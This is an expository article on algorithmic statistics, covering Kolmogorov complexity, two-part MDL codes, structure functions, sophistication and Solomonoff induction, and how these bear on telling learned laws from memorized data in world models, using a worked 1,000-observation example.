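# Separating lawful structure from memorized data in learned world models

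## What does it mean to describe data as a law plus noise?

Algorithmic statistics is a branch of the theory of program length that divides a description of data into a model of the regularities and noise, the detail that the model does not help to shorten. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed this division in talks in the early 1970s, and from 1978 Jorma Rissanen developed a related, practical method, the minimum description length principle. Both are relevant to systems that learn from data, because a system that predicts its past data well may have found the rule behind the data or may have memorized the data, and its record of good predictions looks the same either way.

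### Equal fit, different futures

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the changes depend on an agent's actions. The survey traces the term to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. Some researchers mean only a learned function from the present state and action to the next state, together with a predictor of reward. Others mean a general simulator that can also answer what-if questions. Broadly, a world model in either sense is the part of a learner that represents how its environment works and predicts what comes next.

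Accurate prediction does not show that a system has such a part. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, see little use in calling that a model of the game. Their criteria require that some simple function, such as a linear one, map a network's internal activity to the state of the world. A table can cover every case in tic-tac-toe, but most environments are too large for that, and a table of past cases gives no guidance on a new one.

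Planetary orbits are a less artificial example. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict a planet's next position. Networks given a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse to the earlier points and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Networks given only the most recent positions came to represent the gravitational force, as in Newton's mechanics. Both methods predict the same path for an undisturbed orbit. If the planet is knocked off course, an ellipse fitted to the old points gives the wrong path, while a force calculation can continue from the new position and velocity.

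Testing on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that was not used in training, does not remove the difficulty either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of predictors that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The predictors did equally well on held-out data but performed differently on tests that imitated the conditions of real use. The pattern appeared in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. This can happen even if the predictors have memorized nothing. When many hypotheses fit equally well, choosing among them requires a criterion other than fit, and description length is one candidate.

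### Programs as descriptions

Any digital record can be written as a string of bits, x, and any program that prints x and then halts is a description of x. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop prints it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than a print instruction followed by the string itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s. This regularity is only statistical, but a code that exploits it can describe the string in roughly 7,200 bits.

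The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. Ray Solomonoff had the idea first, in the early 1960s, as the basis for a method of prediction now known as Solomonoff induction. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, recount that his work went almost unnoticed until Kolmogorov cited it in papers that began to appear in 1965.

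The definition depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in language A will run in language B if one puts an interpreter for A in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length c that does not depend on x, so switching languages can lengthen the shortest description by at most c bits. This hardly matters for a long string, but it can matter a good deal for a small sample, where Grünwald warns that the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

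A more serious obstacle is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. A second program could then call it on all strings in order of length, stop at the first string whose complexity exceeds some huge number N, and print that string. The second program is only as long as the first plus the few bits needed to write down N. If N is large enough, the second program is shorter than N bits, yet it prints a string that by definition no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that prints x is still an upper bound on K(x), but someone may always find a shorter program.

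### Code length and the two-part code

Code length is the number of bits needed to write something down. An outcome of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, so an outcome with an even chance takes one bit and an outcome with a 1 in 1,024 chance takes ten. Grünwald explains that every probability distribution has a code with these lengths, apart from rounding, and that every code whose messages can be read one after another without separators corresponds to a distribution. A learner that gives high probability to what then happens is therefore, in effect, a good compressor.

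Compression is evidence of regularity because short descriptions are scarce. There are 2^n strings of n bits but far fewer short messages to assign to them, so any code can shorten at most a fraction 2^−k of the strings by more than k bits. For fair coin tosses, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. This argument holds only if one fixes the code before seeing the data, because afterwards anyone can design a code that represents the observed string as "1".

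Minimum description length (MDL) turns this into a rule for choosing hypotheses. A two-part code first states a hypothesis H and then states the data D with its help, and MDL selects the H that makes the sum

L(H) + L(D|H)

as small as possible. L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the number of bits that the data still need once H is known, which is log2(1/P) when H gives the data probability P. For a table of planetary observations, in an example from Vitányi (2003), in *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions*, the laws of gravity would form one part and the particular settings of the observed bodies the other.

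The sum penalizes both poor fit and excess complexity. A straight line through scattered points takes few bits to state but leaves large deviations to encode. A polynomial of degree n−1 can pass through any n points exactly, but its coefficients take many bits. The basic two-part rule does not fix how to encode hypotheses, which makes L(H) its weak spot. Grünwald presents MDL as a strategy for limited data rather than a belief that the world is simple, and the hypotheses it selects may grow more complex as data accumulate.

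### A thousand observations

Suppose a learner has recorded 1,000 observations, each a 0 or a 1. They alternate (0101...) except at 50 scattered positions, where the value is flipped. A raw table of them takes 1,000 bits.

A learner that only counts how often 1 occurs cannot improve on the table. About half the observations are 1s, and roughly 2^995 strings of this length have exactly 500 ones, so identifying the right string takes about 995 bits on top of the bits that state the count. Vitányi makes a similar point about a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The best model of it within the family of biased coins is a fair coin, although the true cause is plainly something else.

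Now let the hypothesis be that the observations alternate, starting from 0, with 50 exceptions. Assume that this takes 50 bits to state; the real figure would depend on the language. The mention of exceptions is essential, because a law of strict alternation would give these data probability zero and hence an infinite code length. It remains to say where the exceptions are. There are C(1000, 50) ways to choose 50 positions out of 1,000. If sender and receiver number these choices in an agreed order, the sender needs to transmit only one number, at a cost of

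log2 C(1000, 50) ≈ 282 bits.

The whole description takes about 332 bits. Identifying the exceptions takes 282 of those, and a calculation from probabilities gives nearly the same figure. If each observation breaks the pattern with probability 0.05, an exception takes log2(20), or 4.32 bits, and an observation that fits the pattern takes 0.074 bits. Fifty exceptions and 950 observations that fit take 286 bits in total, slightly more than 282 because this method does not fix the number of exceptions in advance.

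The saving is 668 bits. If the code is fixed beforehand, fair coin tosses have a probability below 2^−600 of producing a string that the code shortens by more than 600 bits, so the alternation is not due to chance.

The remaining 282 bits are noise only relative to the chosen hypothesis. If the 50 flips had fallen on every twentieth position, a better law could have described them all with a few extra bits. Nobody can certify that the noise in a given record cannot be compressed further, because that would require computing K(x), which is uncomputable. Semenov and colleagues point out that such a claim can still be refuted, since anyone who finds a shorter description shows that the old model should be replaced.

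### Two ways to memorize

A memorizing hypothesis reproduces past data because it stores the data, raw or compressed. Two quite different kinds of hypothesis fit this definition, and both reproduce the past without error. One stores the alternation law and a list of the 50 past flips, and applies the law from observation 1,001 onward. The other stores all 1,000 observations and then departs from the law, for example by predicting 0 forever.

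| Hypothesis | L(H), bits | L(D\|H), bits | Total | Correct guesses after observation 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any string of 1,000 bits | near 0 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| Alternation with 50 exceptions | 50 | 282 | 332 | 95% |
| Alternation, with the past flips stored | 332 | 0 | 332 | 95% |
| Whole past stored raw, then always 0 | about 1,000 | 0 | about 1,000 | 50% |

The last column assumes that the source keeps alternating and that one observation in twenty is still flipped. Under that assumption, storing the past flips doesn't make the guesses worse, and only the hypothesis that abandons the law guesses badly. Storing the flips could, however, make the learner overconfident. If a hypothesis treats its list of flips as complete, it gives any further flip probability zero and incurs an infinite code length at the next one. If it keeps the 5% rate for future observations, its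 predictions are identical to those of the law.

Grünwald's examples of overfitting, or fitting accidents of the sample, are of this damaging sort. The polynomial through every point usually misses new points by a wide margin. His other example is a Markov chain, a model that predicts each symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. When that number reaches n−1, the chain can give probability 1 to the entire observed string of length n. Its next prediction then depends, in all but trivial cases, on a parameter about which the data contain no evidence.

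The damaging hypothesis looks easy to reject partly because it stores the past observations uncompressed, which makes it by far the longest hypothesis in the table that stores anything. A program can instead store the same 1,000 observations as the law plus the list of flips, and then switch to printing 0s. It needs the 332 bits, about 10 more to write the number 1,000, and a few for the new rule. MDL still selects the law, but by a margin of perhaps 15 bits instead of 668.

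### Why complexity alone does not separate structure from noise

K(x) does not measure how much structure a string contains. A typical string of 1,000 coin tosses has no structure, yet its complexity is about 1,000 bits, which is the maximum for that length apart from a small overhead. In a 1988 passage that Semenov and colleagues quote, Moshe Koppel observed that the description of a random string's structure is empty, so the string is complex but not what he called "sophisticated". For learners with limited computing power, too, uniformly random data contain a great deal of unpredictable information but only a trivial amount of structure, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026).

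Intermediate values of K(x) are no more informative. If the flips have no hidden pattern and the law has no shorter statement, the 1,000 observations have a complexity of about 332 bits. A string of about 310 coin tosses followed by only 0s has the same approximate complexity, and its only regularity is the point where the 0s begin. K(x) is a single total, so it does not show how much of that total a learner could apply to new observations.

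Vitányi rewrites K(x) itself as a two-part code. Up to a constant, it equals the smallest possible sum of the bits that specify a machine and the bits of the input from which that machine produces x. Any shortest program can therefore be read as a machine plus an input, but the formula does not determine where to divide the program, and there are generally many places to do so. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi illustrate this in *Algorithmic Statistics* with a painting, where the meaningful part may be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest.

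Minimizing the two-part total also leaves the division between law and noise undetermined. Kolmogorov used finite sets of strings as models, so a two-part description of x gives a set that contains x and then the position of x in that set. The set containing only x takes about K(x) bits to describe, and the position takes none, so the total is as short as any. Semenov and colleagues call such a description "too specific" because it counts the random peculiarities of x as part of the model. The table above shows the same tie, since the total is 332 bits whether the flips are left over as noise or stored in the law. Kolmogorov's approach breaks the tie by choosing, among the shortest two-part descriptions, the one with the simplest model, which here is the 50-bit law. His structure function and Koppel's sophistication make that choice precise for a single string.

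## How do you find the split for a single string of data, and is it unique?

In Kolmogorov's two-part descriptions, each finite set S that contains a string x represents the hypothesis that x is an ordinary member of S, with nothing else to single it out. The complexity of the model, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that lists every member of S and then halts. Given the list, a further log|S| bits are enough to locate x, where |S| is the number of members and the logarithm is to base 2. The description is therefore split into K(S) bits for the model and log|S| bits for the noise.

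The program that lists the set's members has to halt. Otherwise a very short program could enumerate all strings of complexity at most k without ever indicating that the list was complete, and that set would be a good explanation of every string of complexity k. Vereshchagin and Shen (2017) point out in *Algorithmic Statistics: Forty Years Later* that the theory could then no longer be used to distinguish strings that have a good simple model from strings that don't.

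### The limit on two-part descriptions

A fixed program of c bits can run the shortest program for S, look up the position of x in the list and print the string it finds there. The whole package prints x, so it cannot be shorter than K(x):

K(S) + log|S| + c ≥ K(x).

The constant c is the same for every x and every S, so the two-part total is never more than c bits below K(x). If the total is about equal to K(x), S is a sufficient statistic for x. The term comes from classical statistics, where it means a summary of a sample that loses no information about the unknown parameter.

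The structure function records the best that a model of limited complexity can do:

h(k) = the smallest log|S| among the sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

The inequality implies that, with k on the horizontal axis, this curve lies on or above the diagonal k + h = K(x), up to the constant. A set whose point lies on the diagonal is a sufficient statistic.

The curve also has to fall by at least about one bit for each bit added to k. If one cuts the list of any set containing x into 2^s consecutive pieces of equal length and keeps the piece that contains x, specifying that piece adds about s bits to the model and removes s bits from the position of x in the list. For example, the strings of 1,000 bits that alternate with exactly 50 exceptions form a set of about 2^282 members. Cutting the list into 1,024 pieces turns the 50-bit model with 282 bits of noise into a 60-bit model with 272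 bits of noise. The total is unchanged, but the new model includes ten bits of noise. Vereshchagin and Shen note that the reverse move, from a small set to a larger and simpler one with the same total, is not always possible. They therefore prefer the largest set among those with equal totals.

### The curve for different strings

For 1,000 fair coin tosses, the curve starts on the diagonal because the set of all 1,000-bit strings takes very few bits to describe and leaves 1,000 bits of noise, which is about K(x). The curve then follows the diagonal down to zero. For a strictly alternating string of the same length, the curve starts at the same height but drops to zero almost at once, as soon as k is large enough for a program that prints the string.

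The curve for the record of 1,000 observations that alternate with 50 flips drops sharply at k = 50. This assumes, as before, that the law takes 50 bits and that no better model exists. Until k reaches 50, the only sets available are pieces of the set of all strings, and the curve declines from 1,000 to about 950. At k = 50, there are enough bits to describe the law, and the curve drops to 282. It then follows the diagonal and reaches zero at k = 332.

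Kolmogorov described this last kind of shape in the abstract of a Moscow talk in April 1974, which Semenov and colleagues reproduce. Lacking a simple definition makes a string random only in a negative sense. The string is also random in a positive, probabilistic sense if the curve drops to some value at a relatively small k and then falls by one bit for each bit added to k.

Other strings are less well behaved. Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, proved that almost any curve that respects the two constraints belongs to some string, provided the curve is simple to describe, up to errors of order log n for a string of n bits. They construct the string by collecting all the sets that lie below the desired curve. These sets are too few and too small to cover all strings of length n, and the first string outside them has no model below the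 curve. They show by a further counting argument that this string has models close to the curve.

The extreme case is what Vereshchagin and Shen call an antistochastic string. Its curve declines as slowly as possible until k reaches K(x), then falls to zero. Such a string has no useful model apart from its own complete description. If all but K(x) of its bits are erased, the remaining bits still determine the whole string, given a few extra bits of advice.

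The table compares five strings of 1,000 bits, ignoring logarithmic terms. The last three have about the same Kolmogorov complexity.

| String | K(x), bits | Simplest sufficient statistic, bits | Noise, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | about 1,000 | near 0 | about 1,000 |
| Strict alternation | near 0 | near 0 | 0 |
| Alternation with 50 flips | 332 | 50 | 282 |
| 310 coin tosses, then only 0s | about 332 | about 20 | 310 |
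| Antistochastic string | about 332 | about 332 | 0 |

### Memorization passes the test

For every string x, the set {x} is a sufficient statistic because its total is about K(x), so a learner that accepted any sufficient statistic could answer every problem by storing the data. In the example with 50 flips, the cutting procedure also gives a sufficient statistic at every complexity from 50 to 332 bits, and the model stores more of the flips as its complexity increases.

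Only the demand for the simplest model excludes these. The minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient statistic with the smallest K(S), and the sophistication of x is that smallest complexity. If the total may exceed K(x) by a tolerance of t bits, then

sophistication of x = the smallest K(S) such that S contains x and K(S) + log|S| ≤ K(x) + t.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi interpret the whole curve in these terms. Models to the left of the point where the curve first meets the diagonal underfit, meaning they miss regularities in the data. The model at that point holds all the meaningful information in x. To the right of it, each added bit of model stores one more bit of noise, until the model has stored all the noise at k = K(x).

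Asking for typicality instead of a short total does not exclude memorization either. The randomness deficiency of x in S is

d(x|S) = log|S| − K(x|S),

where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when S is available as an input. If this is near zero, x has no special feature that would make it easier to find in S than by its position. In any set, at most a fraction of about 2^−m of the members have a deficiency above m bits. The observations with 50 flips have a deficiency of about 1,000 − 332 = 668 bits in the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which is the saving that the law achieves, and about zero in the set that the law defines. Vereshchagin and Vitányi compare a typical member to a picture of rain. A sender with a narrow channel can transmit the fact that it is raining and leave the receiver to draw the drops at random.

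Any string x is trivially typical of the set S = {x}, since log|S| and K(x|S) are both about zero. A string can even be typical of a model that the requirement of a short total description would rule out. Let x and y be two unrelated strings of 1,000 coin tosses, and let S be the set {x, y}. The deficiency of x in S is at most about one bit, although S takes 2,000 bits to describe and half of them describe y.

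### Two criteria, one curve

Kolmogorov proposed both criteria but left no account of how they were related. Semenov and colleagues trace the structure function to his talk at a 1973 conference in Tallinn. The only first-hand record of the talk is a photograph of him in front of a blackboard showing the definition. In 1981 he opened a seminar in Moscow and suggested that a string has a statistical explanation if it is a typical member of some simple set. The participants seem not to have known of the earlier proposal, so nobody asked him about the connection. In 1988 Koppel, who named sophistication, replaced the sets with programs that halt on every input. His two-part description of x consists of such a program and an input from which it produces x.

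In 2001 Gács and colleagues asked whether, if a string is typical of some model, there is an equally simple model that gives the string a short two-part code. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that there is. At every level of complexity k, the set that gives the shortest two-part code also has nearly the smallest randomness deficiency that any set of that complexity can achieve. This holds for each individual string, not just with high probability, and it holds even at levels where there is no sufficient statistic and every model misses some of the string's structure.

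Vereshchagin and Shen's version of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose x is typical of a set S with K(S) = i and log|S| = j, but the two-part total is r bits longer than it should be. Someone who already knows x would then need roughly r bits to pick out S. That person could list all the sets of the same complexity and size that contain x, so there must be about 2^r of them. There are at most about 2^i sets of complexity i, with 2^(i+j) entries in total, so at most 2^(i+j−r) strings can appear 2^r times each. A program can collect these strings in about 2^(i−r) batches, none larger than S. The batch that contains x is then a model r bits simpler than S, which removes the excess from the two-part total.

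The theorem matters because nobody can check typicality directly. Someone who proposes a model cannot compute the randomness deficiency and, as Vereshchagin and Shen observe, cannot convince others that it is small. But anyone can compute the length of a proposed program plus log|S| and use that sum to rank competing explanations, and later findings do not undo an improvement in it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that a computation can approach the smallest sum from above, but no computation can steadily approach the value of the best fit from either side. The search therefore leads towards the best model without showing how well that model fits.

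The models in this theory can be probability distributions instead of sets. For a single string x, a set can replace any distribution P, which lengthens the description by order log n bits. The set contains every string to which P gives about as much probability as it gives x, or more. If P(x) is about 2^−m, the set has at most about 2^m strings, and describing it takes only the description of P and the number m. Vereshchagin and Shen mention that a set cannot always replace a distribution when the model has to explain several strings from repeated runs of an experiment. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* extends the results to functions that halt on every input.

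For a while this agreement looked like evidence that the split is objective. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) calls the method robust because different selection principles and model classes give essentially the same measure.

### How much the tolerance matters

The agreement concerns whole curves, but sophistication is a single point on a curve. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports that raising the tolerance by order log n can make a string's sophistication drop from nearly n to about log n. This happens if the curve runs just above the diagonal and touches it only at the far end. Almost the whole description counts as structure while the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the curve and the diagonal, but almost none of it does once the tolerance is slightly larger.

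In 2009, Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed a fix called coarse sophistication, which *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes. It adds the tolerance to the score as a penalty, so a simpler model can be chosen even if it makes the total description longer, but the extra length counts against it. This removes the jump but does not resolve a more basic difficulty that Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) raised in *Two Problems for Sophistication*.

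Bloem and colleagues start from the requirement that a measure of structure should not depend on the choice of programming language. Kolmogorov complexity meets this requirement up to a constant. Sophistication uses a cut-off, so a constant change in a model's description length can move the model across it or back and greatly change the result. In the slides for their talk, *The problem of Sophistication*, they construct languages that cause this problem in both directions.

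The choice of description language can put all of a string's information in the model. Some languages add a constant penalty, which can be arbitrarily large, to every model except sets with a single member. If the penalty exceeds the tolerance, then for any string x, only the model {x} qualifies, and the sophistication of x equals its Kolmogorov complexity.

At the other extreme, the model contains nothing specific to the string x. It can be a universal machine, which can run any other program and has a fixed length. Its input is the shortest program for x, and all of that input counts as noise. The combined length of model and input is within a constant of K(x), the length of that shortest program, for every string. Most definitions rule this out by admitting only models that halt on every input, which a universal machine does not. Bloem and colleagues meet this requirement by stopping the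 machine after a certain number of steps. They set the limit with Ackermann's function, which grows so fast that any program with a remotely realistic running time finishes well before the limit. The modified machine halts on every input and still reproduces practically every string one could encounter.

Suppose the shortest description of a video game recording is two million bits long, half for the game's program and half for the players' unpredictable moves. The intended split counts the program as structure and the moves as noise. But the structure part could instead be a time-limited universal machine, which might take 1,000 bits, with the entire two-million-bit description as its input. The total is then 0.05% longer than the shortest description. If the tolerance allows that, the sophistication of the recording is at most 1,000 bits, and the rules of the game count as noise.

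Fixing one of these two problems makes the other worse. Letting the tolerance grow with log n, as most theorems in the field do, deals with the language that favors {x}, because a constant penalty then ceases to matter for long strings. But the time-limited machine also costs only a constant, so the larger tolerance admits it for every ordinary string that is long enough. Bloem and colleagues conclude that an objective measure of sophistication may be impossible, though they describe their reasons as informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. The constructions alone show that the measure does not do what its inventors wanted for a string like the recording.

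### What the minimal model contains

Even for an unusual string x with high sophistication, the minimal model contains something strange. Suppose a program searches for all strings of complexity at most k, where k is the complexity of x, and numbers them in the order it finds them. Let N be the final count and i the number given to x. When N and i are written in binary with the same number of digits, they share their first r digits, and at the next digit N has a 1 and i has a 0.

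All the strings whose numbers begin with those r shared digits followed by a 0 form a block of about 2^(k−r) strings that includes x. Anyone who knows k and the r digits can find the block by running the search until it is full. The block therefore takes about r bits to describe and leaves about k − r bits of noise, for a total of about k. It is a sufficient statistic for x, and Vereshchagin and Shen's analysis of such lists implies that no other is much simpler.

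The r digits are the leading digits of N. They determine how long one has to wait until only about 2^(k−r) strings remain to be found. That wait is longer than the running time of any halting program of up to about r bits, so knowing the digits would let one decide which programs of up to that length ever halt. This is the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve.

The split is therefore nearly unique in one sense. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that very few sets achieve the best value at a given complexity, and according to Vereshchagin and Shen, all minimal models of about the same complexity contain almost the same information. But that information is not specific to x, because the block depends on x only through the numbers k and r. If a string encoding a weather record and a string encoding a piece of music had the same high sophistication, their minimal models would contain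 the same information about which programs halt. The other strings in the block have similar complexity to x and appear at a similar stage of the search, but they need not resemble x in any way a scientist would recognize.

Semenov and colleagues give an equivalent way to obtain the curve. Let B(k) be the largest number that a k-bit program can print. The shortest description of x that runs within B(k) steps may be longer than K(x), and as k varies, this excess traces the same curve as the excess of the best two-part total over K(x), up to logarithmic errors. B(k) is enormous even for small k, since a very short program can print a number like 2 to the power 10^100. If the shortest program for x finishes within that many steps, the curve reaches the diagonal almost immediately, however rich the content of x may seem to a person.

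### Does high sophistication occur in nature?

Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, draws the conclusion for physical data. The halting sequence is an infinite string with one bit for each program, recording whether that program halts. Its information about x is the number of bits by which access to the sequence would shorten the shortest description of x. Using a theorem from Gács and colleagues, Epstein shows that the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic of x is at most this number plus logarithmic terms.

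Only about 2^(k−r) strings share r leading digits with N, and they are all near the end of the list. Someone with the halting sequence could compute N and then identify x by its place among these strings, using k − r bits instead of k. A string can therefore have high sophistication only if the halting sequence contains a lot of information about it. Every other string has what Epstein calls a flat structure function, which joins the diagonal almost at the start.

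Chance and computation rarely produce such strings. If a program of low complexity defines a probability distribution, the chance of drawing a string with m more bits of halting information than the program has is at most about 2^−m. Vereshchagin and Shen prove similarly that, for any algorithm that uses random bits, the chance that its output lacks a good simple model falls exponentially with the complexity allowed for the model. Epstein extends this to nature using Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate, which is roughly that a sequence with a short mathematical definition and one with a short physical address cannot have much information in common. The postulate is an assumption about physics, while the bounds on algorithms are theorems. If computers with a source of random bits can simulate the processes behind the data, the theorems alone give good reason to think those processes rarely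 produce such strings.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that strings of high sophistication exist, but a theorem of Gregory Chaitin implies that a formal proof system cannot prove that any particular string has sophistication above some constant L. On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models have encoded terabytes of information.

Epstein concludes that unrestricted algorithmic statistics does not study strings in the physical world and cannot distinguish good models of them from bad ones. Following Karl Popper, he contrasts meteorology, which rules out a tropical storm and snowfall in New York within the same hour, with astrology, which rules out nothing. He argues that a class of models is like astrology if it quickly reaches the shortest possible total for every ordinary string. The theory is still useful for characterizing strings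 whose shortest programs run for astronomically long times. This seems right about the unrestricted class, which gives much the same answer for a film, a genome or a record of coin tosses, namely a tiny model and a great deal of noise.

### Restricting the models

Vereshchagin and Shen concede that there is a big gap between these theorems and machine learning, and much of their survey concerns attempts to narrow it. One attempt adds a condition on how the model relates to the data. A short program can find the block from x by running the search until x turns up, but it runs forever on a string that the search never finds. The total conditional complexity of S given x is the length of the shortest program that turns x into S and halts on every other input. A statistic is strong if this length is small, and this condition rules out many blocks whose content is information about halting. *Sophistication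 vs Logical Depth* reports that for some strings, a version of sophistication with a condition of this kind is much larger than ordinary sophistication.

However, the condition does not resolve the problem raised by Bloem and colleagues and by Epstein, because their examples use very simple models. If a set is simple, a short program can ignore x and print the set, and that program halts on every input. Any set with a short description is therefore strong, including the set of all strings that a time-limited universal machine produces from inputs of a given length. For ordinary data, that set can still serve as a model, and the minimal model is still tiny.

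A more effective reply is to limit the class of models. Vereshchagin and Shen study restricted families such as Hamming balls, each of which contains all the strings that differ from a given string in at most a fixed number of places. They recover a version of the link between typicality and short totals, but the proof is harder because the simpler model must now come from the same family. Epstein agrees that restriction would remove the block, but he sees an obstacle to proving that restricted curves can take any shape. The usual proofs use the halting sequence to construct a string from the desired curve, which makes the string one of the exotic ones. He leaves open the possibility that another kind of proof could show that many such strings exist.

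If the class of models is restricted, a model can fail on ordinary data. Epstein's example is the class of Markov chains. Some sequences have a short program even though every pattern of digits occurs in them as often as it would by chance. For a stretch of such a sequence, the description length under the best Markov chain stays well above K(x), and the excess shows that the class has missed some structure. But restricting the class also makes structure depend on the class as well as the string. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) defines the model as containing the structure that a given class can exploit, and the rest as random relative to that class. The 1,000 observations have 50 bits of structure for a class that includes alternation and almost none for the class of biased coins.

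Practical work with minimum description length has always used a narrow class of models and codes that a computer can evaluate quickly, and Epstein recommends this approach for that reason. The search for the best model may still be long. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* shows that some search methods reach the best model after finitely many steps, but the searcher cannot tell when this has happened. A shorter code found during the search may also belong to a model that fits the data worse than the previous one. The theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi does not rule this out, because it applies to the shortest code at each level of complexity, not to every improvement found along the way.

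For a single string, one can still compare models from a stated class, in a stated language, by their two-part totals, and prefer the simplest of those that nearly tie. In the running example, this still selects the 50-bit law over the stored flips. But the comparison doesn't determine which class to use. Some real regularities count as noise if the class is too narrow, as do nearly all of them if it includes a universal machine with a generous time limit. A realistic limit on computing time would at least rule out time limits as large as Ackermann's function.

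## How much weight does Solomonoff induction give to memorized data?

A learner that only has to predict doesn't have to choose a single model. Solomonoff induction keeps every computable hypothesis that fits the past data and averages their predictions, giving shorter hypotheses more weight. Some of these hypotheses store the past data, so how well the average predicts depends on how much weight those hypotheses get.

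### Two forms of one predictor

In its first form, the method uses a universal machine that reads a program bit by bit and writes its output one symbol at a time, without ever erasing anything. Suppose coin tosses supply the program. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program p is 2^−(length of p), so the chance that the output begins with a string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

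The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which x is complete, to avoid double counting. The predicted probability that symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x). Every program here is deterministic, so it either prints x exactly or is excluded from the sum.

The second form averages over probability distributions:

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^−K(ν) × ν(x) over all computable distributions ν.

K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν, and ν(x) is the probability of x under ν. This is ordinary Bayesian prediction, in which each hypothesis's prior weight, here 2^−K(ν), is multiplied by its likelihood, the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The precise definition also allows distributions whose probabilities sum to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives both forms and notes that they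 agree up to a constant factor.

The two sums agree because each hypothesis in the second, a distribution ν, corresponds to a large family of programs in the first. These programs all begin with the same q bits, which contain a description of ν and a routine that turns any further bits into a sample from ν. If the further bits are coin tosses, the output begins with x with probability ν(x). Together, these programs therefore contribute 2^−q × ν(x) to M(x), which is the term for ν in the second sum.

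### Where the noise goes

The example record has 1,000 alternating observations, 50 of them flipped. In the first form, every program that fits the past must print all 50 flips, so every such program contains them in some form. By the definition used so far, all these programs are memorizing hypotheses, including those that apply the law correctly from observation 1,001 onward. A typical program that does so uses 50 bits for the law and 282 bits for the positions of the flips, so it contributes 2^−332 to the sum.

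In the second form, the hypothesis "the observations alternate, and each is flipped with probability 0.05" does not record past flips. Its prior weight is 2^−50, and the flips lower its likelihood to about 2^−282 (or 2^−286 with the rate fixed at 5%). The product is again about 2^−332. Whether the lawful hypothesis memorizes the data therefore depends on which form of the predictor one uses.

Even within the second form, the predictions do not determine the weights. An example comes from a discussion under the essay *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. Let ν be an equal mixture of two distributions, ν0 and ν1. A learner that puts a weight of 1/3 on each of ν, ν0 and ν1 makes the same predictions as one that puts 1/2 on ν0 and 1/2 on ν1. The total weight of "memorizing hypotheses" therefore depends partly on how the same predictor is divided into hypotheses.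 It is more useful to measure the weight of the hypotheses whose predictions differ from the law's.

### The weights after 1,000 observations

Switching to a new rule after observation 1,000 costs roughly 10 to 20 bits, depending on the machine, and the table again assumes 15.

| Hypothesis | Prior, bits | Likelihood, bits | Total | Weight relative to the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation with 5% flips | 50 | 282 | 332 | 1 |
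| The same law up to observation 1,000, then only 0s | 65 | 282 | 347 | 2^−15 |
| Past stored as law plus flips, then only 0s | 347 | 0 | 347 | 2^−15 |
| Past stored raw, then only 0s | at least 1,000 | 0 | at least 1,000 | at most 2^−668 |
| Fair coin | near 0 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 2^−668 |

The raw table has negligible weight, at 2^−668 or about 10^−201. The memorizer that stores the same data in compressed form has far more, about 1/33,000 of the law's weight. That fraction would be about one in a thousand if switching took 10 bits, and about one in a million if it took 20.

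The second and third rows have the same total, although only the third hypothesis stores any flips. Both totals are 15 bits higher than the law's because these hypotheses must also specify when to abandon the law. Storing the flips adds almost nothing to the difference, because the law's total includes the same 282 bits through its likelihood.

This qualifies Hutter's reassurance about theories constructed to fit known evidence. He argues that such a theory is at least as complex as the evidence, so "cheats are automatically penalized". The penalty is heavy if the rival is a short theory that implies the evidence with certainty. If the evidence is noisy, the rival theory also needs bits to encode the noise, and the constructed theory's disadvantage shrinks to the bits needed to encode the switch.

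### The price of a stopping time

The same reasoning applies to any law and any time n. Take a program p that prints the past correctly. Put in front of it a short fixed routine and the shortest code for the number n. The routine runs p until it has printed n − 1 symbols, then prints a different symbol from the one that the law would give. The new program is longer than p by

K(n) + c bits,

where c is the length of the routine. One can do this to every program that fits the past, and each modified program has 2^−(K(n)+c) times the weight of the original. The mixture therefore gives any particular symbol at time n a probability of at least about 2^−K(n), however regular the past has been. This is the lower half of a bound that Hutter proves, and it holds for every sequence.

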